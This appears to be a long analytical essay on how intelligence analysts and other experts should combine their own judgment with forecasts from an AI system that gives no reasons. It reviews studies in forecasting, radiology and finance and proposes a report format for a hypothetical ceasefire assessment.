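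The required vocabulary causes a smaller problem. Analysts must express probability with one of seven terms, such as "unlikely" for 20–45%, "roughly even chance" for 45–55% and "likely" for 55–80%, so her 57% becomes "likely". If 57% is right, a minister who takes "likely" to mean the middle of its range, 67.5%, will be about 10 points too high, which worsens the expected Brier score by 0.011. The psychologist Barbara Mellers, in remarks reported by the National Academies, questioned whether seven terms are enough to convey accurate forecasts. The directive does not prohibit the analyst from writing "likely (57%)".

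The analyst must state her confidence in a separate sentence from the probability. The agencies have never agreed on what confidence levels mean because, as the National Intelligence University explains, the original 2007 directive required them without defining them. One analyst might have high confidence in the 57% because the machine has a long record, while another might have low confidence because nobody can see its evidence, so she should also give the reason for her confidence level.

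Under ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), staff remain accountable for analysis that draws on AI and must be able to challenge or reject its recommendations. Agencies must tell recipients when AI produced or substantially influenced the data they receive, unless security prevents it. The ceasefire assessment would surely qualify, since the machine's forecast moved the analyst from the border between "unlikely" and "roughly even chance" to "likely". However, most of the directive, including the disclosure rule, exempts free public tools that an agency uses unmodified and on the same terms as everyone else. An analyst who took her 60% from such a tool might have no duty under the directive to tell anyone.

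A separate December 2024 standard covers citations, including citations of generative AI, according to Federal News Network. Pangea Research, which teaches open-source methods, says analysts must treat an AI tool as a source and give enough detail for a reader to judge it, such as the model's version and the prompt. The ceasefire analyst can supply those details. But if the vendor keeps the system's training data and searches secret, the minister will learn from her citation which machine produced the 60% and very little about why.

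### A prediction market that hardly anyone cited

American intelligence agencies have tried supplying accurate numbers without a narrative. *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022) examines what happened to two projects that collected forecasts from crowds.

The first was a prediction market that opened in 2010 on the agencies' classified network. Participants traded for points instead of money. About 4,300 people made about 190,000 forecasts, which proved more accurate than the predictions in ordinary intelligence reports. In the second project, which ran from 2010 to 2015, people gave probabilities directly, and the best forecasters' answers got more weight. The project produced the original superforecasters, and its forecasts were more accurate than the market's.

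Neither project had much effect on what the agencies wrote. One interviewee estimated that finished reports cited the market only 10 to 20 times before its funding ran out in 2020. No interviewee knew of any attempt to include the second project's forecasts in a finished report.

Samotin and colleagues interviewed 25 officials and analysts who knew the projects and sorted their explanations into five categories. One person's answer could fall into several categories.

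| Obstacle | Share of interviewees | What they described |
|---|---|---|
| Bureaucratic politics | 60% | No office in charge, no career reward, fear of a record of mistakes |
| Lack of interest | 56% | Numbers that did not seem useful for decisions |
| Perceived efficacy | 48% | Ignorance of how accurate the forecasts were |
| Ease of use | 8% | No time, no convenient app |
| Lack of transparency | 8% | Distrust of an unfamiliar method or its source |

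On these figures, the missing explanation hardly mattered. Only two people raised transparency, and one of them mainly wanted a trusted office to issue the forecasts. The other said that listeners who don't understand a method tend to discount its results.

The 8% probably understates the problem. One interviewee said that readers struggled to interpret probabilities without the logic behind them, which neither project supplied systematically. This complaint is about missing reasons, but it appears under lack of interest. The same person thought that analysts might have used the market more if its output had been easier to cite under the rules for documenting their inferences. The main question also invited answers about budgets and offices, because the researchers asked how to get new forecasting projects past the research stage and make them permanent. Someone who ignored the market because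 its forecasts came without reasons might still have answered that it needed a powerful sponsor.

The bureaucratic obstacles were still real. The National Intelligence Council, which produces the agencies' joint assessments, took over the market and then handed it back to the research agency that had built it, which decided that running a finished system was not its job. Attaching an explanation to every forecast would not have removed those obstacles. It also would not have satisfied the interviewee who thought that most important decisions don't depend on whether a risk is 20% or 40%, although the ceasefire example shows that some do.

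When the researchers asked what a report should include alongside a crowd's forecast, most interviewees wanted to know how the method worked. Others wanted to know who had taken part, how earlier forecasts had turned out or what evidence lay behind the number. Perry World House (2022), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, recommended presenting crowd forecasts with context and writing forecasts into the agencies' guidelines.

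An analyst can question a crowd of forecasters more easily than a machine, because the analyst could in principle call some of them. If readers ignored forecasts from anonymous colleagues who gave no reasons, they may well ignore forecasts from software that gives none.

### What officials ask of an AI-based assessment

*AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024), an Alan Turing Institute report commissioned by British intelligence bodies, examines how to present such assessments. It draws on interviews and focus groups with 30 people, and on an exercise in which 16 senior officials dealt with a fictional threat to an election using results from an imaginary AI classifier.

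The officials scrutinised the AI's results much more than they normally would other intelligence. All of them were uncomfortable with results that nobody could interpret, and they asked for corroboration from interpretable sources. They had more faith in AI's ability to detect events than to identify causes, and they thought its results could justify an investigation but not a high-stakes action on their own. One admitted to knowing too little about AI to decide with any confidence.

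A machine's forecast is most valuable when it contradicts the other evidence and turns out to be right. If ministers accept a forecast only when their other sources corroborate it, they will use the machine mostly when it adds little to what they already know. It would be better to ask for corroboration of particular facts that the forecast depends on, such as the late payments, which an official can check without waiting for a second source that also predicts collapse.

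One exercise with sixteen officials can't establish how ministers in general would react, and the researchers acknowledge that people may behave differently when someone is watching. The imaginary classifier also lacked a long record of scored forecasts, which the ceasefire machine has.

Hughes and colleagues recommend presenting the information in layers. A reader with no technical knowledge should be able to understand the main assessment, and details of the system's performance and limits should be available on request. They also propose optional expert briefings just before important decisions and a formal scheme for approving AI systems. They want guidance on when to mention AI, because its role is sometimes so minor that mentioning it would only distract. Their interviewees thought that in most cases a statement that AI had contributed would be enough.

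That would be too little for the ceasefire, where the machine determined the wording of the conclusion, because the minister needs to know how far it moved the forecast. The study's proposal for summarising technical uncertainty has a similar weakness. Analysts would reduce the measures of a model's performance to its accuracy and consistency, and then to a single rating of statistical confidence. A machine that has an excellent record but gives no reasons could then receive the same rating as a mediocre one that shows all its evidence, even though the minister can question only the second.

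British standards contain much the same conflict as American ones. They require assessments to be auditable and comprehensive, among other things. Hughes and colleagues warn that an opaque system makes an assessment harder to audit, but that refusing to use AI could leave it less comprehensive.

Dstl's *Human-centred ways of working with AI in intelligence analysis* (2023), guidance from the British defence ministry's science laboratory, distinguishes puzzles from mysteries. A puzzle, such as where a brigade is now, has a definite answer that more information can reveal. A mystery depends on human behaviour, and analysts can only judge which signs to watch. This distinction may help the analyst set the minister's expectations. Whether the ceasefire will hold is a mystery, so she can't promise the minister an answer, however much technical detail she has about the machine.

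### A reason to leave the machine out

Readers may take analysts less seriously when they disclose that they used a machine. In a finance experiment, investors responded less to analysts' forecasts when the analysts had used AI. That reaction could be sensible if the investors thought the AI made the forecasts worse, and ministers may not behave like investors. But an analyst who expects to be taken less seriously for using a machine has an incentive to present its forecast as her own.

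She may do this without deciding to. Only 15% of the analysts in Anthropic's trial mentioned the agent when they explained their choices, though nobody had penalised them for using it. Working conditions may also encourage the habit. In *Judgment Under Tempo* (September 2026), Edmondson, an American naval intelligence analyst, argues that digital platforms which reward speed and easily read results can gradually make deeper understanding harder to sustain. A memo with an unexplained gap takes longer to read than one with a confident number and three matching reasons, and it invites questions.

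### A format for the ceasefire report

The analyst could follow the layered approach by putting a few plain sentences at the top of her report and a fuller record in an annex. The top might read:

*The ceasefire is likely to collapse within 90 days (57%). The neighbour that pays one of the armies was late with its last two payments. Our own account of the war supports a risk of 45%. We have raised it because a forecasting system with a better record than ours gives 60%, for reasons we cannot check.*

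The annex would separate what she believed before seeing the machine's forecast from what she learned later.

| Entry | Ceasefire assessment |
|---|---|
| First forecast | 20%, written before seeing the machine's |
| Reasons held then | Both armies are short of ammunition, the neighbour wants quiet before its election, and commanders profit from trade |
| Machine's forecast | 60%, with the date, the system's version and the exact question |
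| Machine's record | Brier score of 0.178 on past questions, against the analyst's 0.190 on the same ones; only a dozen concerned armed conflict |
| Reasons found afterwards | The last two payments came late, which she learned from calls she made because the machine's answers depended on the payments |
| Her revised forecast | 45% |
| Final forecast | 57%, giving the machine a weight of 0.77 |
| Confidence | Moderate, because the system's record is good but includes few wars |
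| Still unexplained | The machine's forecast is 15 points above her revised one |
| What would change the forecast | About 23% if the neighbour keeps paying and 73% if it stops; the next payment is due in two weeks |

The hardliners do not appear, because she looked for evidence of their rise and found none.

She can describe the unexplained gap more precisely using the answers she collected earlier. The machine gives a 30% chance that the payments will continue, and she now gives 40%. That difference accounts for only 5 of the 15 points, so the minister can see that even perfect information about the payments would not settle the disagreement.

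The last row applies the same weight to the two sets of conditional forecasts. These numbers are less reliable than the 57%, since AI systems are weaker on conditional questions. They also don't show what would happen if the ministry paid the soldiers itself. The analyst should put that warning beside the numbers, because a minister will naturally read them as a case for sending money.

That row also shows how a forecast can fit into methods that analysts already use. *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro, 2026), from the research organisation RAND, proposes adding forecasting to established techniques instead of replacing them. Its examples include scenario planning, which works through several possible futures, and red teaming, in which a group argues against the prevailing view. The two payment scenarios are a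 small version of scenario planning. To apply red teaming, the ministry could ask a colleague to make the best case that the machine is right, using only evidence that somebody can check. If the colleague found none, that would be worth reporting too.

Evidence supports some of this format. The analyst needs to write down her first forecast so that she can work out how much the machine's forecast changed it. The exact percentage is also worth including, because research that Samotin and colleagues cite found that differences as small as 30% versus 35% carry reliable information, and that such details can influence national security professionals' decisions.

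The case for including the machine's record is mixed. Officials want to see track records, but in the age-guessing experiment, telling people how accurate their adviser was did not meaningfully change how they used its advice. The analyst should therefore combine the forecasts herself rather than leave the minister to choose between 45% and 60%.

The other parts are proposals. Separate entries for earlier and later reasons would probably expose rationalisation, and an entry for the unexplained gap would probably discourage people from inventing an explanation. None of the studies described here tested whether a report in this form leads to better decisions. Dstl's researchers found it hard to measure AI's effect on real intelligence work because they rarely knew what would have happened if people had acted differently and had few analysts available for experiments.

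A ministry could still test this format on closed cases. It would give officials the same assessment either in this format or as an ordinary memo, with a machine forecast that was badly wrong in some cases, and compare how often they acted on the bad forecasts. It should also ask officials how much they trusted the analyst, because if they trusted her less for admitting what she could not explain, analysts would soon stop admitting it.

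Making the format compulsory would reduce that risk, because a candid memo would no longer look weaker than other memos. Sixty percent of the American interviewees supported a similar rule requiring analysts to mention the crowd's forecast and explain any disagreement with it. Opponents feared that analysts would treat it as a formality, which could easily happen with a ten-entry form. The ministry could require the full annex only when the machine's forecast changes the word that describes the probability, as it did here, and accept a single sentence otherwise.

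## Judging how general the problem is

The ceasefire analyst has a causal account of the war and a forecast that contradicts it for reasons she can't check, and she must wait 90 days to learn whether the forecast was right. A radiologist, a stock analyst or a job counsellor may share only some of these conditions. Their employers can test whether staff have the same problem, but not by comparing results from before and after the machine was introduced.

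### Testing a workplace

Complementarity means that people and the machine do better together than either does alone. To test for it, an employer needs three scores on the same cases: people alone, the machine alone, and people who can see the machine's output. The employer should decide at random which cases come with the machine's output, because people who can choose may consult it mainly on the hardest cases.

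A hospital can show a doctor the same X-ray twice, some weeks apart, and include the machine's output only once. A ministry can't do this with a live ceasefire, because the war will have changed in the meantime. For each question, it would have to randomly assign some analysts to forecast with the machine and others without it.

The scores don't show how far each person moved towards the machine's forecast, or whether they formed their reasons before or after seeing it. To find out, the employer can have staff write down their own forecast and reasons before they see the machine's. Because this may change how staff use the machine, a separate group should work with it as usual.

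The table shows some possible results as Brier scores, where lower is better. As in the earlier example, the analysts score 0.190 alone and the machine 0.178.

| Score together | How individuals moved | What it probably means |
|---|---|---|
| 0.170 | A little on some questions, a lot on others | Complementarity, with analysts adding what the machine lacks |
| 0.178 | All the way to the machine's forecast | Adoption, which adds nothing to the machine's accuracy |
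| 0.179 | Everyone 40% of the way | Partial adjustment, with too little weight on the machine |
| 0.185 | Four in ten all the way, the rest not at all | The two-way dilemma, with some adopting and some rejecting |
| 0.190 | Hardly at all | Rejection |
| 0.200 | Mostly when the machine was wrong | People follow the machine's mistakes and ignore its good forecasts |

Giving the machine's forecast the same weight every time would score 0.176 at best, so analysts can score 0.170 only if they know when to trust the machine and when not to. The score is almost the same whether all analysts adopt the machine's forecast outright or all move 40% of the way toward it. An employer who looked only at accuracy therefore could not tell whether analysts had abandoned their own views or partly kept them.

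The employer also cannot detect rationalisation from accuracy scores. Two ministries could both score 0.178 by adopting every forecast, even if staff in one cite the machine's record in their memos and staff in the other write that hardliners are gaining ground. To identify rationalisation, the employer has to compare the reasons in the final memos with the lists that staff wrote beforehand, and look for reasons added without new evidence.

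Accuracy takes the longest to measure. If the analysts' and the machine's forecasts typically differ by about 15 percentage points, the employer needs roughly 800 resolved questions to have the usual 80% chance of detecting the gap between 0.190 and 0.178. Detecting the small gain from the best fixed weight would take more than 4,000 questions. A foreign ministry will never have that many ceasefire forecasts to score, so it has to rely partly on evidence from fields with more cases.

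### What the meta-analyses found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis, a study that combines the results of many experiments into one estimate. It covers 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), by the same researchers, addresses the same question only for generative AI, which produces text or images, and draws on an almost entirely different set of experiments.

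Both express differences as Hedges' g, the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one. The brackets give 95% intervals.

| | 2024, mostly older kinds of AI | 2026, generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI, compared with people alone | +0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | +0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| People with AI, compared with the better of people alone and AI alone | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |
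| Results behind the second comparison | 370 | 171 |

People therefore did better with AI than without it, but on average the stronger of the two would have done better still alone. The shortfall is larger in 2026, but the intervals overlap, so this isn't good evidence that people have become worse at working with AI.

The 2024 analysis left some doubt about whether the shortfall would last because, as *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out, the shortfall disappeared when the researchers looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023. The 2026 update makes it unlikely that newer AI had solved the problem.

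In the 2024 study, the result depended on the type of task. When people chose among fixed options, people and AI together scored 0.27 below the better of the two working alone. When they created something, such as a text or an image, they scored 0.19 above it. The gain in creative work comes from only 34 results and could be chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Forecasting whether a ceasefire will collapse is closer to choosing among fixed options.

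Whether people or the AI were better at the task mattered more. The combination beat both by 0.46 when people were better, but fell 0.54 short of the AI when the AI was better. One set of experiments shows this contrast across different tasks, using the same design and equally accurate AI.

| | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
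| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine. A rough calculation supports this, assuming that each question had two possible answers and that people's mistakes were unrelated to the machine's. People and the AI would have disagreed on 48% of the hotel reviews, and the AI would have been right in 69% of those disagreements. People's final answers were right in only 60% of these cases, so they would have done better by always accepting the AI's answer. On the bird task, people's own answers would have been right in 61% of the disagreements, but their final answers were right in 86%.

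This is awkward for the ceasefire analyst, because the machine has a better record than she does. The people who most need to know when to overrule a machine may be the least able to judge. But we can't tell from the bird and hotel-review results whether an expert with good sources on one war is an exception.

Results also vary widely around the averages. In the 2024 analysis, about 98% of the variation between results reflected real differences between experiments rather than sampling error. Someone who knows only that a workplace combines people with AI can therefore predict very little about how well the combination will work.

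The 2026 analysis has weaknesses. AI agents searched for the studies, read them and extracted the numbers. When an agent built on another company's model rechecked 30 papers at each stage, it agreed with 90% of the decisions about which abstracts to keep and 83% of those about which full papers to include. It found no errors in the extracted averages, spreads or sample sizes. The researchers' own checks were equally small. More seriously, only 54 of the 451 experiments compared the person and AI together with the better of the two alone, so we still can't tell from most research on generative AI whether the person added anything. Removing eight outlying experiments reduced the shortfall to 0.20, which was statistically significant (p = 0.004).

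In 2026, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone. This can be consistent with the experiments in which explanations failed to help people spot a machine's mistakes, because if the machine is usually better than the person, anything that makes people follow it will improve their results. Vaccaro and colleagues report no matching gain over whichever was better, the person or the machine.

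Experiments in which people and AI handled different parts of a task had better results on both comparisons. The retail method also divides the work this way, with a forecaster reporting a special event and the system estimating its effect. However, the researchers tested many factors without correcting for the number of tests, and the experiments that divided the work may have differed from the others in other ways.

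### Reading a shortfall

People using a machine forecast can do worse than the better of person and machine alone for several reasons, so doing so doesn't prove that they can't integrate the forecast with what they know.

Researchers usually learn whether people or the machine did better from the same experiment that tests the combination, which makes the standard it is held to slightly too high. Suppose people and the machine are each right 70% of the time, and a small study measures both with a standard error of 3 percentage points. The higher of the two measured figures will average about 71.7%, so a combination that is also right 70% of the time will seem to fall short by about 1.7 points, on average, because of sampling error.

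Combining an analyst's judgment with a machine's forecast sometimes adds little or no accuracy. In the earlier example, when the analyst's errors overlapped heavily with the machine's, even the best combination was barely more accurate than the machine alone, so any small mistake would have made her less accurate than the machine. Researchers should therefore also estimate how accurate an ideal combination would have been, as one group did for radiologists.

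Analysts may also fall short of the machine because they give its forecast too little weight. For example, when everyone moves 40% of the way toward that forecast, they score 0.179 against the machine's 0.178. Each analyst might have revised her account of the war sensibly but moved her forecast too little. The remedy for this numerical mistake is to calculate the weight from past records.

The comparison can also miss a complete failure. An analyst who copies every forecast and learns nothing will score exactly as well as the machine. If she then invents an explanation for each forecast, her accuracy won't change, but the minister will get bad information about how to save the ceasefire.

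### Radiologists who saw an AI's probabilities

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest version of the radiology experiment behind the advice to give each case either to a person or to the AI. In the experiment, 227 professional radiologists assessed chest X-rays from 324 past patients. They gave the probability of each abnormality and said whether they would treat or follow it up. The researchers varied whether the radiologists saw the AI's probabilities and whether they saw the patient's clinical history, which the AI had never used. Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers judged accuracy by the average opinion of five experienced specialists.

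The AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Given one patient with an abnormality and one without, it would assign the higher probability to the patient with the abnormality 85% of the time. Statistically combining the AI's probability with a radiologist's unaided one would raise this to 88%, so the two together could have been more accurate than the AI alone.

Seeing the AI's probabilities moved the radiologists' own estimates 18% closer to the AI's, but did not make the estimates more accurate on average. Seeing the clinical history did improve accuracy, reducing the average distance between the radiologists' estimates and the specialists' verdict by 4%. The radiologists had useful private information and paid attention to the AI's predictions, but failed to combine the two.

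To find out why, Agarwal and colleagues fitted the loosened version of Bayes' rule that researchers also tried on the age-guessing experiment:

log(odds after seeing the AI) = b × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + d × log(odds before)

A person who combines all the evidence correctly has b = d = 1 and counts only the part of the AI's evidence that she didn't already have. The estimates were b = 0.26 and d = 0.88, so evidence from the AI strong enough to quadruple the odds multiplied them by only about 1.4.

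Underweighting alone can't explain the result. Someone who moves a quarter of the way in the right direction still ends up closer to the truth, so the AI should have helped a little. The fitted model could reproduce the harm only if radiologists made a second mistake, treating the AI's evidence as unrelated to their own although both came from the same X-ray.

Suppose 10% of patients have a condition. A radiologist examines a shadow on a patient's scan and puts the chance of disease at 5%, while the AI puts it at 30%. By itself, the AI's estimate is evidence of disease because it is well above 10%, so she raises her own. But the AI may have been reacting to the same shadow, which she has already judged harmless. Perhaps only 4% of patients with these two estimates are ill, in which case she should have lowered hers slightly.

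The researchers grouped the radiologists' assessments by how ignoring the overlap would change them. The assessments were on average 0.22 away from the specialists' verdict, on a scale from 0 to 1, and ignoring the overlap affected that distance as follows.

| Effect of ignoring the overlap | Share of assessments | Change in distance when the AI was visible |
|---|---|---|
| Right direction, no overshoot | 25.1% | −0.095 |
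| Right direction, possible overshoot | 52.4% | +0.032 |
| Wrong direction | 22.5% | +0.042 |

The average change, weighted by each group's share, is +0.002, or almost nothing. The AI helped a good deal in a quarter of the assessments and did a little harm in the rest. It tended to help when the radiologist was unsure or the AI was confident that nothing was wrong, and to hurt when the AI was unsure or the radiologist was confident that nothing was wrong.

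As a group, these radiologists moved part of the way towards the AI's answer, which in some cases was wrong. The two-way dilemma doesn't predict this partial movement. The radiologists varied widely, and 48% of them improved with AI help. They gave probabilities and decisions without reasons, so the experiment can't show whether anyone rationalised.

The AI was an academic model published in 2019, and the radiologists had only a short training session with it, including 50 examples. With practice, they might learn to allow for the overlap. The researchers calculate that if they did, many more cases should go to a radiologist with AI help. Without that improvement, even when missing a disease was extremely harmful, the best policy involved a radiologist in only 51% of cases, and in most of those the radiologist worked without the AI.

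Other radiologists have followed a machine much more closely. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 40 mammograms, 12 of them with a deliberately wrong AI rating. The wrong ratings cut inexperienced readers' share of correct answers from 79.7% to 19.8%. Very experienced readers' share fell less, from 82.3% to 45.5%. The AI supplied a finished category, which is easier to copy than a probability is to weigh.

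Pranav Rajpurkar, one of the researchers behind the X-ray experiment, has described his field as "stuck between distrust and dependence", according to the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2025). That is close to the two-way dilemma, and together the two experiments show both halves of it. But they used different machines, images and kinds of advice, so they don't show that an individual radiologist faces only those two choices.

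The problem also arises with human advice. *Source-Dependent Deference* also describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the medical advice, but some of it was labeled as AI advice. Inaccurate advice made decisions worse whichever label it had.

It isn't clear whether radiologists revise their beliefs the way other people do. Of a dozen rules that Agarwal and colleagues tried in an early version of their study, the loosened Bayes' rule that ignores overlap fitted radiologists best. That rule did much worse in the age-guessing experiment than inertial updating, in which people move part of the way to the nearest belief that fits the advice. But Kovach and colleagues know of no earlier attempt to fit inertial updating to real data, so nobody seems to have tested it on radiologists. A ministry should measure how its own analysts respond before borrowing a rule from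 either study.

### Forecasters with a chatbot

In *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024) come closer to the ceasefire analyst's subject. In November 2023 they asked members of the public six questions about the end of the year, such as how many migrants would reach Europe by sea in December. After exclusions, 991 people remained. Some could consult an assistant built on GPT-4 Turbo, then a leading language model, that was instructed to follow the habits of superforecasters. Others could consult the same model instructed to be overconfident and to neglect base rates (how often similar things happen). A control group had a much weaker model that would not make forecasts.

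The good assistant reduced people's average error by 24% compared with the control group. The deliberately poor one reduced it by 28%, and the difference between the two could easily be chance (p = 0.391).

People can't have achieved this by simply copying the poor assistant's forecasts. When the researchers asked each assistant directly, the poor one's forecasts were less accurate than the good one's on all six questions. The poor assistant overestimated the number of migrants by 471%, compared with 20% for the good one. Its forecast for the number of commercial flights was 46% too high, while the good one's was 4% too low, yet the people using the poor assistant made smaller errors.

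Schoenegger and colleagues suspect that discussing the questions in numbers made people think harder. The assistants may also have given people a rough idea of scale on subjects they knew nothing about. One question asked about Bitcoin's hash rate, the computing power behind the currency, and many people seem to have confused it with the price. The typical forecast in the group with the poor assistant was five orders of magnitude higher and much closer to the truth. Without that question, the good assistant reduced errors by 41% and the poor one by 29%, so the question explains why the poor assistant seemed better, but not why it helped.

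Every participant had some kind of assistant, and the researchers did not score the assistants alone on the same scale as the people, so the trial can't compare people alone, assistants alone and people with assistants. Participants didn't record a forecast before consulting the assistant, so nobody can calculate how much they changed their minds. Probably few of them had a causal explanation of Bitcoin's hash rate that a machine could contradict. The trial is good evidence that a talkative assistant can help people who start with little knowledge, but it has almost no bearing on experts who disagree with one.

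The missing comparison matters more with newer models. In 2023 it was reasonable to assume that a person with a language model would forecast better than the model alone. Now that the best systems match superforecasters, an ordinary forecaster with access to one could easily make the system's forecasts worse.

*Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (2026) is a small recent test. It put 78 people into teams of three, 12 teams working without AI and 14 with one of four language models. It sorted the people with AI into those who took the model's answer with little added reasoning, those who used it to check a guess they had already made, and those who reasoned back and forth with it. The last two groups show that people find ways to use a machine besides adopting or ignoring its answer. But participants fell into these styles on their own, and the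 styles overlapped with their abilities, so a group's greater accuracy may have had little to do with its style. Three or four teams per model are also too few to show much about which model is best.

Much of the data for a larger test already exists. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) used 21,302 forecasts that 500 people made on 422 ForecastBench cases, which language models had also answered, so there are scores for both people and machines. Researchers would still need to show the machines' forecasts to a random half of a similar group of people.

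*Hybrid Intelligence Forecasting*, a review of research on combining human and machine forecasts, concludes that hybrid systems are often more accurate. It also finds large gaps in what researchers know about how far people should trust the machine, how to handle forecasts that share errors, and how people and machines can learn from each other over time. Software can improve accuracy by averaging two forecasts whose errors differ, even if no analyst changes her mind. Explaining the combined number to a minister is harder, and most of the gaps the review identifies concern that task.

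### Stock analysts with too much to read

A machine can also make experts less accurate without contradicting them. In *Generative AI for Analysts*, Xue, Zhang and Zhu (2026) studied analysts' reports from before and after December 2023, when the data company FactSet added an AI tool called Mercury to its platform. Mercury answers questions about financial data and draws charts from it. Using 46,853 observations, each pairing a report with a company it covered, they compared the change in reports that cited FactSet with the change in reports that didn't.

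Reports citing FactSet came to use 26% more sources, 24% more topics and 21% more analytical methods, and they were more likely to appear within three days of a company's results. But their earnings forecasts became 0.157 standard deviations less accurate relative to other analysts' forecasts for the same company. For comparison, an earlier study of tired analysts found a loss of 0.225 for each forecast an analyst had already issued that day.

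The loss was concentrated among analysts who followed many companies, worked in small teams or revised several forecasts on the same day. For the others it was weak or absent. Xue and colleagues attribute this to overload. Mercury made information easy to find, but someone still had to check it and decide what it meant overall. Reports citing FactSet also began to contain more conflicting signals about earnings, and reports with more of these signals had less accurate forecasts.

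The researchers tested this by giving the signals from the reports, along with company accounts and recent forecasts, to a random forest, a standard machine learning method. Its accuracy did not fall for the later FactSet reports, even in the groups where busy analysts had done worse. That suggests the information was still good and the analysts had run out of attention. The check is clever but not decisive, because the researchers trained the random forest partly on later data, which may have inflated its accuracy.

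A bigger difficulty with the study is that analysts who cited FactSet in a report may not have used Mercury, and that analysts chose their own data platform. Xue and colleagues found no similar change among users of three rival platforms, so a general trend is an unlikely explanation. But the analysts who turned to FactSet could have differed in some other way that explains part of the result.

Mercury's answers also came with traceable sources, so opacity was not the main problem. The finding is still relevant to the ceasefire analyst, who spent hours questioning the machine and phoning her contacts before she understood why it gave a 60% forecast. A colleague who follows twenty conflicts might be just as willing to do this but not have the time. If such colleagues adopt or reject most forecasts without trying to explain them, their workload may be a better explanation than any habit of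 mind.

### Five fields compared

The table compares the main studies from each field on the features that make the ceasefire case hard. A dash means the evidence does not settle the point, and "No" means the researchers did not measure the feature.

| Field and users | Own view beforehand | What the machine revealed | Time until the outcome | What users did | Rationalisation measured? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
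| Forecasting: tournament volunteers | Estimated from a separate group | A number and a range, no reasons | — | Moved about 14% of the way | — |
| Forecasting: public with a chatbot | — | Reasons, on request | About five weeks | Made smaller errors than the control group; movement unknown | No |
| Medicine: radiologists | Yes, recorded | Probabilities, no reasons | — | Moved towards the AI, no average gain | No |
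| Employment services: counsellors | Yes, inferred from their ratings | A probability and a rating, plus six inputs for some | A year or more | Did worse on high-risk cases when they saw the inputs | — |
| Retail: demand forecasters | Yes, from years of experience | — | 2 to 13 weeks | Improved forecasts for established products, worsened them for new ones | — |
| Finance: stock analysts | Yes, but not recorded | Data with traceable sources | When the company reports | Wrote richer reports, forecast less accurately | No |

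The radiologists and the counsellors are most like the ceasefire analyst. Both groups had their own expert views and received a number they couldn't fully check. The counsellors also had to wait a year or more to learn whether a job seeker had found work, which makes it very hard to learn when to trust the machine. The retail forecasters soon saw what customers had bought, and they produced some of the best results for human judgment. But with so few studies, quick feedback is only one of several possible reasons for their success.

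No cell in the last column is a "yes". The medical students who saw an AI's diagnosis gave probabilities, which don't show whether they invented reasons either. Anthropic's trial came closest to measuring rationalisation, because analysts had to explain choices that a coin flip had influenced. But the trial's agent gave them arguments that might have genuinely persuaded them.

An employment service could collect its missing data with fairly little extra work. Counsellors already record a rating for each person, so the service could ask a random half of the counsellors to type their reasons before the machine's rating appears, and ask all of them for reasons afterwards. It wouldn't have to wait a year to see who found work, because the comparison uses only the two sets of reasons.
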